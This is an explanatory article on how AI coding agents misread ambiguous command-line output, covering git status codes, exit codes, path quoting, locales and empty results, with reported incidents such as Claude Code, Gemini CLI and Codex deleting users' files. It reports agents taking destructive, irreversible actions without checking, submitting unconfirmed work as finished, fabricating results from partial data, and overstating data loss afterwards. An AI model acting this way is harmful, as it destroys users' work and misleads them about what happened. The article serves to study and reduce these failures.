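# How AI agents misread ambiguous tool output, and how to measure it

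## Tool output and how an agent reads it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action, running it through a tool and reading the result. The tool can be a web search, a database or a booking system. Agents that write software or manage computers mostly use the command line, where they enter the same commands a programmer would and get text back. Tool output is everything a tool returns after a call, including error text and status fields, and it is nearly all the information the agent has apart from its instructions and training.

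Most tool output is benign, meaning that it comes from ordinary software and nobody intends it to mislead. An agent can still misread it, that is, form a false belief from it about the state of the world. For example, the agent may believe that a file is in a folder when it is not, or that a payment failed when it went through. A bad plan or a mistyped command can cause the same damage, so identifying a misreading requires finding the point in the agent's cycle where things went wrong.

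### One turn of the cycle

The model writes a command as text, and a program around the model, the harness, runs the command and determines how the result appears to the model. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who connect the company's Claude models to a command line, describes one turn. Claude returns a block containing a command, such as `ls *.py` to list the Python files in a folder. The developer's application runs it in a shell (the program that interprets commands), which stays open so that the working folder carries over to later commands. The application sends the output back as text, and Claude either requests another command or answers the user.

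A command can write to two text streams, standard output for results and standard error for errors and warnings. When it finishes, it also returns a number called the exit code. Under the convention in GNU's *Exit Status*, a page of the manual for the Bash shell, zero means success and any other value, up to 255, means failure. Bash returns 127 if it cannot find the command, 126 if it finds the file but cannot execute it, and 128 plus *N* if operating system signal number *N* killed the program.

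Otherwise, the meaning of an exit code depends on the program. GNU's *Exit status*, from the manual for the basic file and text commands, lists fourteen programs that depart from the plain scheme. One is `test`, which checks a condition, such as whether a file exists, and exits with 1 when the condition is simply false. When a pipe feeds one program's output into the next, the exit code is that of the last program, as *Exit and Exit Status* notes. So `pytest | tail -5`, which runs a test suite and keeps the last five lines of output, will normally exit with zero even if every test failed.

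The harness determines how much of this reaches the model. The sample code in Anthropic's guide merges the two text streams and omits the exit code, though the application can flag a call as failed. OpenAI, in *Shell*, asks developers to capture both streams and the outcome separately, and Microsoft's documentation for the same interface shows the exit code in its own field. An older OpenAI sample adds a sentence only when the exit code is not zero. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates practice tasks for agents, starts every result with whether the command succeeded or failed.

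The harness Terminus 2 gives the model less information than any of these. According to *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026), Terminus 2 sends keystrokes to a terminal and captures the screen. It can run a new command separately and get its exit code, but it cannot recover the exit codes of commands it typed earlier.

The same model can score very differently in different harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compared public entries on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in one harness and 76.4% in another. Harnesses also differ in how they manage memory and check finished work, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the way they display output.

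After receiving a tool's output, the agent forms a belief about the world (the reading step), chooses an action based on it (the planning step), and writes a command meant to carry out that action. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of command-line agents, lists interpreting feedback and formulating commands as separate competences, but notes that such competences depend on each other in operation. It is less clear that the model computes them separately. The formal loop in *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) goes straight from observation and memory to a proposed action, with no belief in between. An observer has to infer the belief from what the agent writes and does next, which is not always possible.

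### What makes an output ambiguous

The idea is older than language models. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 1996, describes a robot that leaves an office to reach a printer and may end up in either of two places that both look like "hall". Each place calls for a different move, so a robot that treats them as one place cannot act optimally. Researchers call this perceptual aliasing. *Perseus* (2011) describes the standard response, in which the robot keeps a probability for every state it might be in and uses those probabilities to choose its actions.

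Ambiguity in tool output can be defined similarly. Let *K* be everything the reader knows, namely the output's format and what earlier outputs have shown. Let *S(o, K)* be the set of states of the world that could have produced output *o*, given *K*. The output is ambiguous for a task if *S(o, K)* contains two states that share no best next action, where "best" means best for someone who knew the true state. The same output can therefore be ambiguous for one task but not for another.

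Because the definition depends on *K*, it also separates two kinds of ambiguity. The first is format ambiguity, where learning the format is enough to shrink *S(o, K)* to states that call for one action. For example, someone who has never used `test` could take an exit code of 1 to mean "the file is absent" or "the command broke", but reading the manual resolves the ambiguity. If an agent gets this wrong, it has misread the output.

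In other cases, the reader knows the format, but the output still fits two possible states. This is state ambiguity, and only a further query can resolve it. An agent that picks one state and carries on understands the text but errs by acting without checking.

State ambiguity is common wherever a tool changes something on another computer. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) separate what the agent sees from what happened on the server, and call a tool atomic only if its response faithfully encodes the change of state. A payment request that times out after reaching the server breaks that condition, because the error message is the same whether or not the payment went through. A follow-up query can also mislead for a while. Some systems take time to copy an update between machines, so a lookup straight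 after a successful change may return the old state.

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond to ambiguous tool output. In twelve tasks, the first attempt at a booking, refund or similar operation returned a status such as "pending", with a note that the result was unconfirmed. Each agent did every task twice, once where the operation had taken effect and once where it had not, with identical text up to that point. Every task included a permitted way to check whether the operation had taken effect. The ambiguous reply occurred in 310 runs. The agent checked before any retry in 63 of them, retried first in 12, and did neither successfully in 235. In most of those 235 runs, the agent went on to submit its work as finished.

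That is a poor record, but all fifteen models were open-weight, and three of them completed no task even under normal conditions, so the rate probably doesn't represent leading models. The researchers also devised this classification after the runs, and it is based on the order of calls, not on what any agent believed.

Checking is not always right, either. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best guess about the state is wrong, *L* the harm from acting on a wrong guess, and *c* the effort of a query that settles the matter, with harm and effort measured on the same scale. Checking is worthwhile when *p × L* is greater than *c*. By this rule, listing the folder after every trivial command wastes time, but a single lookup is worthwhile before repeating a refund.

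### The same wrong command from different causes

In a constructed example, an agent has to put `report.txt` and `summary.txt` into a folder called `archive`. It runs `mv report.txt archive`. The command prints nothing and returns an exit code of zero.

The Open Group's *mv*, part of the standard for Unix-like systems, allows two outcomes here. If `archive` was an existing folder, the report is now inside it. If nothing of that name existed, the report is now an ordinary file called `archive`. Under the standard, `mv` writes nothing to standard output in either case, so no harness could have passed on a difference. GNU's *Target directory* also warns that a successful `mv` does not guarantee which of the two results occurred.

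The next action depends on whether the folder `archive` exists. If it does, `mv summary.txt archive` finishes the job. If it doesn't, `archive` is the renamed report, and the command normally overwrites its contents with the summary, again printing nothing. Plain `ls` prints the names `archive` and `summary.txt` in both cases. `ls -l` shows the difference by starting a folder's line with `d` and an ordinary file's line with a hyphen.

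Now suppose the folder never existed. An agent that runs the second `mv` straight away has acted without checking. But an agent that does check can still arrive at the same destructive command:

- **By a misreading.** It runs `ls -l`, sees the name `archive`, overlooks the hyphen at the start of the line and concludes that the folder is there.
- **By a bad plan.** It reads the hyphen correctly and knows that `archive` is a file, but decides to move the summary first and create the folder afterwards. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) would class this as a logic error, a category that includes illogical ordering and missing prerequisites.
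- **By a badly written command.** It reads the listing correctly and plans sensibly: create a folder under the temporary name `archive.new`, move both files in, rename it at the end. Then it drops the suffix and writes `mv summary.txt archive`.

The report is lost every time. Only the steps before the command, and whatever reasoning the agent wrote down, tell the cases apart.

### Faults that resemble a misreading

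In its guide, OpenAI warns developers about planted instructions, which are text hidden in a web page or file to steer the agent. An agent may understand such text correctly and still make the mistake of obeying it. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) therefore has separate labels for misread tool output and unsafe trust in outside content.

Tool output can also be false. If a tool returns the wrong balance for an account, an agent that reads the output correctly will still form a false belief, even if it knows the format. To measure the harm, *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) held the agent's loop fixed and varied only how truthful the tool results were. Clean results helped a great deal, but persistently misleading ones could push performance below that of an agent with no feedback.

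Treating incomplete data as complete is a borderline case of misreading. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) introduced faults into tool calls and found that 6–26% of the affected runs ended in a confident fabrication. The rate was highest, at up to 38%, for faults that returned partial data, whereas flat denials tended to produce an honest report of failure. An agent that accepts a partial result as complete has misread it if something in the result shows that data is missing. Otherwise, the output is ambiguous at best, and the agent's mistake, if it made one, was not looking further.

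Agents also sometimes ignore clear output. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. On AppWorld, which consists of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the help text described a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". That text appeared in 97.54% of gpt-oss-120b's attempts, but the model used the command in only 0.53%. On Terminal-Bench, agents came across the solution file in 79–81% of runs and opened or ran it in 37–50%. Giving gpt-oss-120b a larger reasoning budget raised its use of the file on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%, which fits inattention better than deliberate restraint. Restraint might still explain some of the unused solutions, since an agent could reasonably regard a leaked answer as off limits.

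Miscalculation is simpler. An agent that correctly reads "48 of 60 tests passed" and reports a pass rate of 90% has an arithmetic problem.

### Why the cause matters

Each of these faults needs a different fix. A listing that spelled out "file" or "folder" would help the agent that overlooked the hyphen, but not the one that never ran a listing. That agent needs a habit of checking before it acts, or a harness rule that requires it. Neither change would correct the order of steps in a bad plan or restore a dropped suffix. Planted instructions and false data need defences outside the reading step.

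A safeguard can sometimes prevent the damage even when no one knows the cause. If the agent had written `mv summary.txt archive/`, with a slash at the end, `mv` would have stopped with an error in every version of the example. But the agent would still misread the next listing.

A pass or fail score records none of this. Published failure lists do cover why agents fail, but they categorize misreadings differently. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) puts misinterpreted tool output under tool use, while *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) discusses misinterpreted feedback under planning.

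A passing score can also hide a fault. Zhu and colleagues found 235 runs with neither a successful check nor a retry. The agents reached the goal in 52 of the 119 runs where the operation had happened to take effect, and in none of the 116 where it had not.

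## Codes, paths and messages that can be read two ways

Coding agents rely heavily on Git, a program that records the history of a project's files. The command `git status` lists what has changed. An agent often runs it just before saving or discarding work, so misreading the output can lead the agent to save the wrong changes or discard work it should have kept.

### The two letters in `git status`

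Git compares three versions of each file: the one in the last commit (a saved snapshot of the project), the one in the index, where changes wait for the next commit, and the one on disk, in the working tree. With the option `--short`, `git status` prints one line per file, starting with a two-letter code. According to Git's manual page for the command, the first letter normally gives the state of the index and the second the state of the working tree. A blank counts as a letter and means "unmodified". Here is a constructed example:

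```
M  app.py
 M notes.md
MM test.py
D  .env
?? build/
```

The change to `app.py` is in the index and will go into the next commit. The change to `notes.md` exists only on disk. `test.py` has one change in the index and a later one on disk. The index no longer contains `.env`, and Git isn't tracking anything in `build/`.

A reader who looks only at the letter will treat the first two lines alike. If an agent takes the `M` beside `notes.md` to mean "ready to commit" and runs `git commit`, the commit succeeds because other files are in the index, but it leaves out `notes.md`. The same commit records the earlier change to `test.py` and omits the later one. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and assume that the change to `app.py` is not yet in the index. If it then runs plain `git diff`, which compares the index with the working tree, the output won't mention `app.py`, and the agent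 may decide that the file never changed.

The harness can make this worse by trimming blanks from the start and end of captured text, as many programs do. If ` M notes.md` is the first line, trimming turns it into `M notes.md`, which differs from the line for an indexed change by a single space. A script that drops the first three characters of each line to get the file name will then get `otes.md`.

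In these cases, knowing the format is enough, but the line for `.env` is harder. The command `git rm .env` removes a file from both the index and the disk, while `git rm --cached .env` removes it only from the index. After the second command, the file would normally also appear as `?? .env`. But Git doesn't list ignored files unless asked to, and developers who stop tracking a file of passwords usually tell Git to ignore it as well. The output is then `D  .env` after either command. An agent that concludes the file is gone may create a new one from a template and overwrite the working passwords. Running `ls .env` first would show whether the file is still there.

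Git's status codes can also be ambiguous for submodules, which are Git repositories inside another repository. In the short format, a capital `M` means that the submodule is at a different commit from the recorded one, a lower-case `m` that files in it have changed, and `?` that it contains untracked files. The option `--porcelain`, which gives scripts a format that stays the same across versions of Git, prints `M` for all three. Running `git add` in the outer repository records the submodule's new commit but can't add changed or untracked files inside it, so an agent that reads `M` as "add this and commit" may leave those files uncommitted.

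During an unresolved merge conflict, the letters change meaning again. Each column describes one side of the merge, and `DU notes.md` means "deleted by us". In an ordinary merge, "us" is the user's current branch. The manual also counts a rebase as a merge here, but a rebase replays the user's own commits on top of another branch, so "us" is that other branch and "them" is the user's own work.

Suppose a user tells the agent to keep the user's side of every conflict. In a merge, `DU notes.md` means that the user deleted the file, so `git rm notes.md` is correct. In a rebase, the same line means that the other branch deleted the file and the user edited it, so `git rm notes.md` discards the user's edit. The default long output of `git status` shows that a rebase is in progress, but the file lines in the short format look the same in both cases.

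### Which file a line refers to

For a renamed file, the short format prints the old name, an arrow and the new name, as in `R  old.py -> new.py`. The option `-z`, which Git recommends for machine parsing, drops the arrow, reverses the order and puts a NUL, an invisible character with the value zero, after each name. The same rename becomes `R  new.py`, NUL, `old.py`, NUL. If a harness drops the NULs, the model gets `R  new.pyold.py`.

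In a constructed case, an agent has to remove what is left of the old file. If it expects the old name first, it runs `rm new.py` and deletes the only copy on disk. The second name also has no status code of its own, so a script that treats the first two characters of every entry as a code will read `ol` as the status of `old.py`. Version 2 of the porcelain format also puts the new name first, even without `-z`.

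Git can print a file name differently from how it is stored. It puts names with spaces in quotation marks, and by default it writes non-ASCII characters as octal codes, so `café.txt` appears as `"caf\303\251.txt"`. Bash doesn't decode these codes inside double quotes, so if an agent pastes the name into a command, the command fails with "No such file or directory", and the agent may believe that someone has deleted the file. With the `-z` option, Git prints the name unchanged.

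The same line can also refer to two different files. Suppose a project has one `config.yml` at the top and another in `src`, and the agent is working in `src`. With `--short`, Git gives paths relative to the current folder, so ` M config.yml` means the file in `src`. With `--porcelain`, Git gives paths from the top of the repository, so the same line means the top-level file. The `status.relativePaths` setting can make the short format start from the top too.

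An agent that gets this wrong might try to undo the change by running `git restore config.yml` from inside `src`. The command restores the copy in `src`, which had no changes, and prints nothing. The agent then treats the change as undone, although it is still there.

### Prefixes and tildes

`git diff` shows the lines that differ between two versions of a file, under a header like this constructed one:

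```
--- a/src/config.yml
+++ b/src/config.yml
```

Here `a/` and `b/` are labels for the old and new versions, and the path after them starts from the top of the repository. An agent that mistakes `a/` for a folder will try to open `a/src/config.yml` and get an error. It may then report the file as missing or, worse, create it at that path.

Always stripping the first part of the path is also unsafe. Git's configuration documentation describes a setting, `diff.noPrefix`, that removes the labels. With that setting on, `a/config.yml` is a file in a real folder called `a`, and an agent that strips the `a/` will edit the top-level `config.yml` instead. Running `patch` with `-p1` causes the same problem because it removes the first part of every path, so `src/config.yml` in a diff without labels becomes `config.yml`.

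Another setting, `diff.mnemonicPrefix`, chooses letters according to what Git is comparing: `i/` for the index, `w/` for the working tree, `c/` for a commit and `o/` for an object, such as one file from an earlier commit. A header with `c/` and `i/` shows changes waiting for the next commit, while one with `i/` and `w/` shows changes that are only in the working tree. A reader who expects `a/` and `b/` could mistake any of these prefixes for a folder.

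The labels also inconvenience people. Hutterer (2024), in *[PATCH] diff*, proposed new Git settings because `a/` and `b/` get in the way when someone double-clicks a path in a terminal to select it. Hutterer wanted to use the prefix `./`, which still works with `patch -p1` and, unlike `a/`, forms part of a valid path.

Subversion, an older version control system, uses a tilde (`~`) as a status code, as in the example line `~ qux` in its manual, the SVN Book. In *What does the Subversion status symbol mean*, Dance (2009) reports seeing the code after a tracked file turned into a folder. A reply quoted the manual's definition: Subversion tracks the item as one kind of object (a file, directory or link), but a different kind has replaced it. Git's closest equivalent is `T`, for "type changed".

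In a Unix shell, however, an unquoted tilde at the start of a word means the user's home folder. Rooney (2006), in *Re*, answered a Subversion user whose commit had failed and whose status output was `~ doc/app`. Rooney explained the code and suggested removing the item with the ordinary `rm` command. This is sensible advice if the reader knows which part of the line is the path. An agent could instead read the line as `~/doc/app`, a path in the home folder, and delete whatever is there. If it copied the whole line after `rm -r`, the command would target both the entire home folder and `doc/app`. This failure is hypothetical, but agents have run very similar commands.

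### Copying output into a command

Before running a command, a shell replaces an unquoted `~` with the path of the home folder, replaces an unquoted `*` with a list of matching file names, and splits the text at spaces. A program that prints file names normally does none of this, so a name copied correctly from a listing can mean something else in the next command.

A folder can be named `~`. This usually happens when a program other than the shell gets a path like `~/cache` and takes the tilde literally. `ls` then lists `~` among the project's other folders. On Linux, recent versions of `ls` put quotation marks around such a name on a terminal but leave them out when another program captures the output, so an agent may not see the warning that a developer would.

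A Docker article promoting the company's own sandbox for agents describes a case involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to this account of GitHub issue 12637, from November 28, 2025, the agent had created a folder named `~` by mistake. It later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without a confirmation prompt. The shell replaced the tilde with the path of the home folder before `rm` started.

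It isn't clear that the agent misread anything. It may have understood that `~` was a stray folder in the project but failed to quote the name. `rm -rf ./~` would have removed the right folder. Or it may have concluded from an earlier listing that `~` now stood for the stray folder, which would be a false belief about how the shell would interpret its next command. Docker's account describes the command and its purpose but not the agent's reasoning, so it fits both explanations.

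Even less is known about a more famous case from December 2025. A user asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository, and it ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, which deleted the home folder on the user's Mac. In its article, Docker offers several guesses about why `~/` was there, including that the agent took "clean up" to cover the home folder, but says that nobody knows. Willison (2025) quotes Claude, which examined the log and told the user that the Claude Code instance had "accidentally included" the home folder. This later comment doesn't explain why the agent wrote the command.

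A folder named `~` in that repository would help explain the command, because some listings add a slash to folder names and would have shown it as `~/`, next to `tests/` and the others. Neither account mentions such a folder. fegome90-cmd reported a similar command from a different agent in August 2025 (*Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*), also without an established cause.

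On Windows, quotation marks and backslashes cause many of the problems. Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) recounts a Reddit post about a script that OpenAI's Codex wrote to remove Python's cache folders. The script used backslashes to escape the quotation marks around each path, but the escaping failed when the script, running in PowerShell, passed its deletion command to the older `cmd.exe`. This reduced the path to a single `\`, which Windows treats as the root of the current drive, so the script deleted the contents of the user's F: drive. The error was in how Codex wrote the command, and no tool output was involved.

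*[Windows] Agent Shell*, a report on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes a similar error followed by what seems to be a genuine misreading. According to the user, the agent tried to delete a folder on drive D: with `rmdir /s /q`. The path ended in a backslash, which cancelled the closing quotation mark, and the command began deleting from the root of the drive. In this mode, `rmdir` prints nothing when a deletion succeeds, so the output showed only failures. The agent got exit code 32 and a "sharing violation", which means that another program has a file open.

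That message often accompanies a harmless failure, such as a temporary folder that Windows won't release yet, and according to the user, the agent interpreted it that way. But the error text also listed paths far outside the target, including `\Program Files\cursor` and `\System Volume Information`, which an attempt to delete one project folder should never touch. If the user's account is right, the agent overlooked these paths. The correct next step was to stop everything, whereas a locked temporary folder only requires trying again later.

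### Paths that don't lead where they seem to

In August 2026, a Reddit user reported that Claude Opus 5 had deleted their files during a backup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent thought it had put the backup in the wrong place, ran `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"`, and then replied, "Sorry, typo." The user wrote that the whole drive was gone. Rocky (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 backup glitched and straight-up deleted users’ folders!*, pointed out that the command in the user's images covers only the profile folder, which still includes the desktop, documents, downloads and pictures.

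The path comes from a Unix-style shell on Windows, such as Git Bash, which writes `C:\Users` as `/c/Users`. Both articles suggest that this form led the agent to mistake the user's own folder for a temporary one. That would be a misreading, but the explanation is the journalists' inference. Tom's Hardware introduces it with "It seemed", while Rocky states it as fact without citing any of the agent's reasoning.

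The agent could have arrived at this command in at least one other way. If a script contains the path `/c/Users/harih/backup` and an ordinary Windows program runs it, the program may take the first slash as the root of the drive and create `C:\c\Users\harih\backup`. In Git Bash, the stray folder would be `/c/c/Users/harih/backup`. An agent that understood this could still delete the real profile by leaving out one `/c` and cutting the path short, which would fit the word "typo". However, neither article reports such a folder, and the reply came after the deletion, so it is weak evidence for either explanation. The images document only the command. In either case, listing the folder first would have shown the user's desktop and documents.

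The September 2026 case involves Windows junctions, which are links that look like folders but lead to other folders elsewhere on the disk. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* adds that the project analyzed historical stock-options data and that the agent had done most of its other tasks successfully.

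Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that the developer had asked for an update to a mirror, a second copy of the project. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, and according to the developer's analysis, the script followed them into the live project and deleted files there. It also damaged the folder where Git keeps the project's history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another server.

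The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions. The developer attributed 7,332 of them to the old mirror and the remaining 48,218 to the live project. The explanation of the cause also comes from the developer. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss, and TechRadar notes that the original Reddit post is gone. The agent told the developer that it had broken something, but only after the script had finished.

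The reported mistake is in the script. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* also describes it as generated code that failed to recognize certain links. Windows does mark these links in directory listings, where `dir` prints `<JUNCTION>` instead of the `<DIR>` it prints for an ordinary folder. But none of the accounts shows the agent looking at such a listing, so they don't support calling this a misread listing.

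Even someone who knows about links can easily write such code. In Python, for example, `os.path.islink`, the usual test for a symbolic link, returns false for a junction, and the separate test for junctions, `os.path.isjunction`, arrived only in version 3.12. The reports don't establish which language or test the agent's script used, but if it used a test like `os.path.islink`, the ambiguous output was a single "false" that the agent never saw.

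This was probably not the only such accident. *Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters* (yurukusa) lists a GitHub issue in which `rm -rf` followed junctions and deleted the `C:\Users` directory. Symbolic links, the more common type on Linux and macOS, can mislead a script even without recursive deletion. *The Symlink Trap* (Bob, 2026) describes a cleanup script that compared files in two places and deleted one of each identical pair. Some pairs were a single file that the script had reached by two paths, one of them through a link. A match could therefore mean two copies or one file reached twice, and deletion was safe only when there were two copies. The script deleted ten files that had no duplicate.

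### Messages in other languages

Many programs translate their messages. On Linux and macOS, the language depends on the locale, a group of settings in the user's environment. `LANG` sets the default, `LC_MESSAGES` the language of messages, `LC_NUMERIC` the decimal mark and `LC_TIME` the form of dates, while `LC_ALL` overrides the individual settings. Putting `LC_ALL=C` before a command normally produces untranslated output, which for most programs is English. Windows uses its display language and regional settings instead.

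When there are no changes to commit, `git status` prints "nothing to commit, working tree clean" in English and "nichts zu committen, Arbeitsverzeichnis unverändert" in German. A model that can process German can interpret the second message directly, but a script that searches for the English phrase won't find it. Agents often write such scripts or pass output through a filter like `grep`.

In a constructed example, an agent must switch branches only if there is no unsaved work. It runs `git status | grep "nothing to commit"` on a machine set to German. There is no unsaved work, but Git reports this in German, so `grep` prints nothing and returns exit code 1, as it would on an English machine with unsaved changes. The agent concludes that there is work to save and creates a needless commit, or tells the user that it can't continue. The error is more dangerous when a script searches for a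 failure message, because a script that looks for "Permission denied" will miss "Keine Berechtigung" and may report success.

Matching the sentences in Git's long format is unreliable even in English, because that format is subject to change at any time. The two-letter codes are the same in every language.

The Cursor forum also has a case with Chinese output. *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive* describes an agent that tried to remove one empty folder from the desktop. An extra layer of quotation marks damaged the path, and by the poster's analysis `rmdir` ran on the root of drive C: instead. The tool returned about 95 kilobytes of text, with a path on each line followed by "拒绝访问" ("access denied").

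This output is easy to misread in any language. Each "Access denied" line marked a file that `rmdir` had failed to delete, and there were no lines for the files it had deleted. An agent could conclude that Windows had blocked the whole command and that nothing had been deleted. It might then try again with administrator rights and delete much of what was left.

The paths were a clue to the correct reading. They began with `\PROGRA~1`, Windows' short name for `Program Files` (the tilde is part of the name), and the folder on the desktop was unrelated to `Program Files`. The amount of text was another clue, since deleting one empty folder should print nothing. A reader who knows no Chinese could notice both clues, and the report doesn't show that the language contributed to the damage.

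Docker's article describes an English equivalent. In October 2025, a developer reported that Claude Code had run `rm -rf` from the root of a Linux system. The logs contained thousands of "Permission denied" lines for system folders such as `/bin` and `/boot`, but by then all the user's files were gone.

#### Text in the wrong encoding

Text reaches the harness as bytes, which the harness must decode with the right encoding, or table of characters. Chinese versions of Windows often use an encoding called GBK for command-line output. If a program decodes the GBK bytes for "拒绝访问" ("access denied") with a Western European table, the result is `¾Ü¾ø·ÃÎÊ`. A model may recognize this as wrongly decoded text, or it may mistake it for a sign of a corrupted file or a crash.

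Garbled file names are harder to interpret, because the error may be in the display or in the name itself. In a constructed listing, a file appears as `rÃ©sumÃ©.txt`. Its name may be `résumé.txt`, displayed incorrectly, or an earlier program may have created the file with the garbled name. If the display is wrong, a command with the garbled name fails, and the agent may conclude that the file doesn't exist and create an empty replacement. If the file's name is actually garbled, that command works and one with the corrected name fails.

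Two different names can also look identical. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, allows `é` to be written as one character or as a plain `e` followed by a separate accent. Both look the same in a listing, but Git's numeric form shows the first as `\303\251` and the second as `e\314\201`.

#### Numbers and dates

Most English-speaking countries write one and a half as 1.5, and Germany writes it as 1,5. The marks that group thousands are often swapped too. If a program on a German system reports free disk space as "1.234 MB", more than a gigabyte is free, but an agent that reads it as just over one megabyte might start deleting files to make room. Scripts can also misread such numbers. Under English settings, `awk`, a common text-processing tool, will usually read "1,5" as 1.

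Dates are worse because both readings often look reasonable. Suppose it is April 5, 2026, and an agent has to delete backups more than two weeks old. A listing shows one dated `03/04/2026`. If the date is in American order, the backup is from March 4 and the agent should delete it, but if it is in British order, the backup is from April 3 and may be the most recent one.

Sometimes another date in the listing shows the order, since `25/03/2026` can only have the day first. If every day in the listing is 12 or lower, the agent needs to check the regional settings or ask for the date in another format before it deletes anything.

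## Empty and truncated output

When a tool returns nothing, the agent has to work out why. In a hypothetical example, an agent wants to delete the function `load_rates` from a project's `lib` folder. To check whether the code in `app` uses it, the agent first runs `grep -r load_rates app`, which searches every file in `app` for that name, and gets an empty result.

If an agent uses `grep` to search `app` for `load_rates` and gets no output, the function may be unused and safe to delete. The search may also have missed callers that are in another folder or that build the name at runtime by joining `load_` and `rates`. Another possibility is that `app` doesn't exist. In that case `grep` writes an error to standard error, which the agent won't see if the harness captures only standard output or if the agent added `2>/dev/null` to discard errors. For commands like `mkdir` and `mv`, empty output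 normally means success.

### What the exit code adds

`grep` returns 0 if it finds a match, 1 if it finds none and 2 if an error occurs. In the example, a 2 would reveal the missing folder. A 1 would rule that out, but it could still mean either that the function is unused or that the search term was badly chosen.

Other programs use the same numbers differently:

| Program | 0 | 1 | Other values |
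|---|---|---|---|
| `grep` (searches text) | Found a match | Found no match | 2: error |
| `diff` (compares files) | Files are the same | Files differ | 2: error, such as a missing file |
| `find` (lists files) | No errors, with or without matches | Error, such as a folder it couldn't open | |
| `pytest` (runs Python tests) | All tests passed | Some tests failed | 5: found no tests |
| `curl` (fetches web pages) | Got a response, even "404 Not Found" | Unsupported protocol | 22: the server returned an error and the user had set `--fail` |
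| `robocopy` (copies files on Windows) | No errors, nothing to copy | Copied files successfully | 8 or higher: some copies failed |

A harness that labels every non-zero exit code as a failure will therefore mislabel a `grep` without matches, a `diff` that found a difference and a successful `robocopy`. An agent that relies on the label may try to repair a command that worked. An agent that treats 1 as harmless because it is harmless for `grep` may also ignore a 1 from `find`, where it means the list of files may be incomplete.

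Similar commands can also use exit codes differently. Unlike `diff`, `git diff` returns 0 whether or not it finds differences, unless the user adds an option such as `--exit-code`. An agent that runs `git diff > changes.txt` and checks only the exit code could wrongly conclude that nothing has changed.

Agents can lose the exit code through their own commands. As with `pytest | tail -5` earlier, a search piped into `head -20` to shorten the result would normally return 0 in all of these cases. Adding `|| true` has the same effect. In a script that begins with `set -e`, which tells Bash to stop at the first failing command, a plain `grep` that finds nothing ends the whole script. The agent then gets an exit code of 1 with no explanation, and may look for a fault in a step that never ran.

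When the exit code doesn't explain why a search returned nothing, the agent can search for something that should match. Almost any folder of Python code contains the word `import`, so if a search for `import` also returns nothing, the problem is the folder or the search options, not the function's name.

### The Gemini CLI case

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta reported that Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, had destroyed most of the files in a project after an attempt to create a folder failed. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells Gupta's account.

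Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename a folder from inside it, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there instead. It ran `mkdir` to create the folder, but the command failed, and the agent started moving files as if the folder existed.

According to Gupta's analysis, the Windows `move` command renames a file when the destination doesn't exist, the same ambiguity as in the earlier `mv` example with `archive`. Suppose the files were `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt`, and the missing folder was `new`. The first move renames `a.txt` to `new`. The second move overwrites that file with `b.txt`, and the third overwrites it again with `c.txt`, so only the contents of `c.txt` remain, in a file whose name looks like a folder's.

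The output of `move` would not have exposed the error, because the command normally reports "1 file(s) moved" whether it moves a file into a folder or renames it. A directory listing after `mkdir` would have shown the problem. WinBuzzer reports that Gupta's analysis identified this missing step, a "read-after-write" check. A listing after the first move would also have been early enough, because the agent had only renamed one file by then and had lost nothing.

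The explanation of the overwriting comes from Gupta. The Windows `move` command requests confirmation before replacing a file when typed at a prompt, but not when run in a batch script or with the option `/Y`, so the explanation also depends on how Gemini CLI ran the command. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to July 21, summarizes it cautiously, and links to a "purported record" of the session.

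It is also unclear whether the agent misread the result of `mkdir`. In its final message, the agent wrote that the command "likely failed silently" and that it had "misinterpreted" the moves as successful, but this was a guess made after the loss. A commenter quoted the message in a Hacker News thread copied on frontpage. If `mkdir` printed an error and the agent overlooked it, that was a misreading. If the agent received no text, the output was ambiguous, because `mkdir` on Windows also prints nothing when it succeeds, and the agent's mistake was failing to check whether the command had worked.

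In the same message, the agent told Gupta that the data was lost, although it had found only that the project folder was empty and could not search outside it. An empty folder shows only that the files are no longer there. They could have been intact elsewhere, and by Gupta's account one of them still existed.

### Empty results from online services

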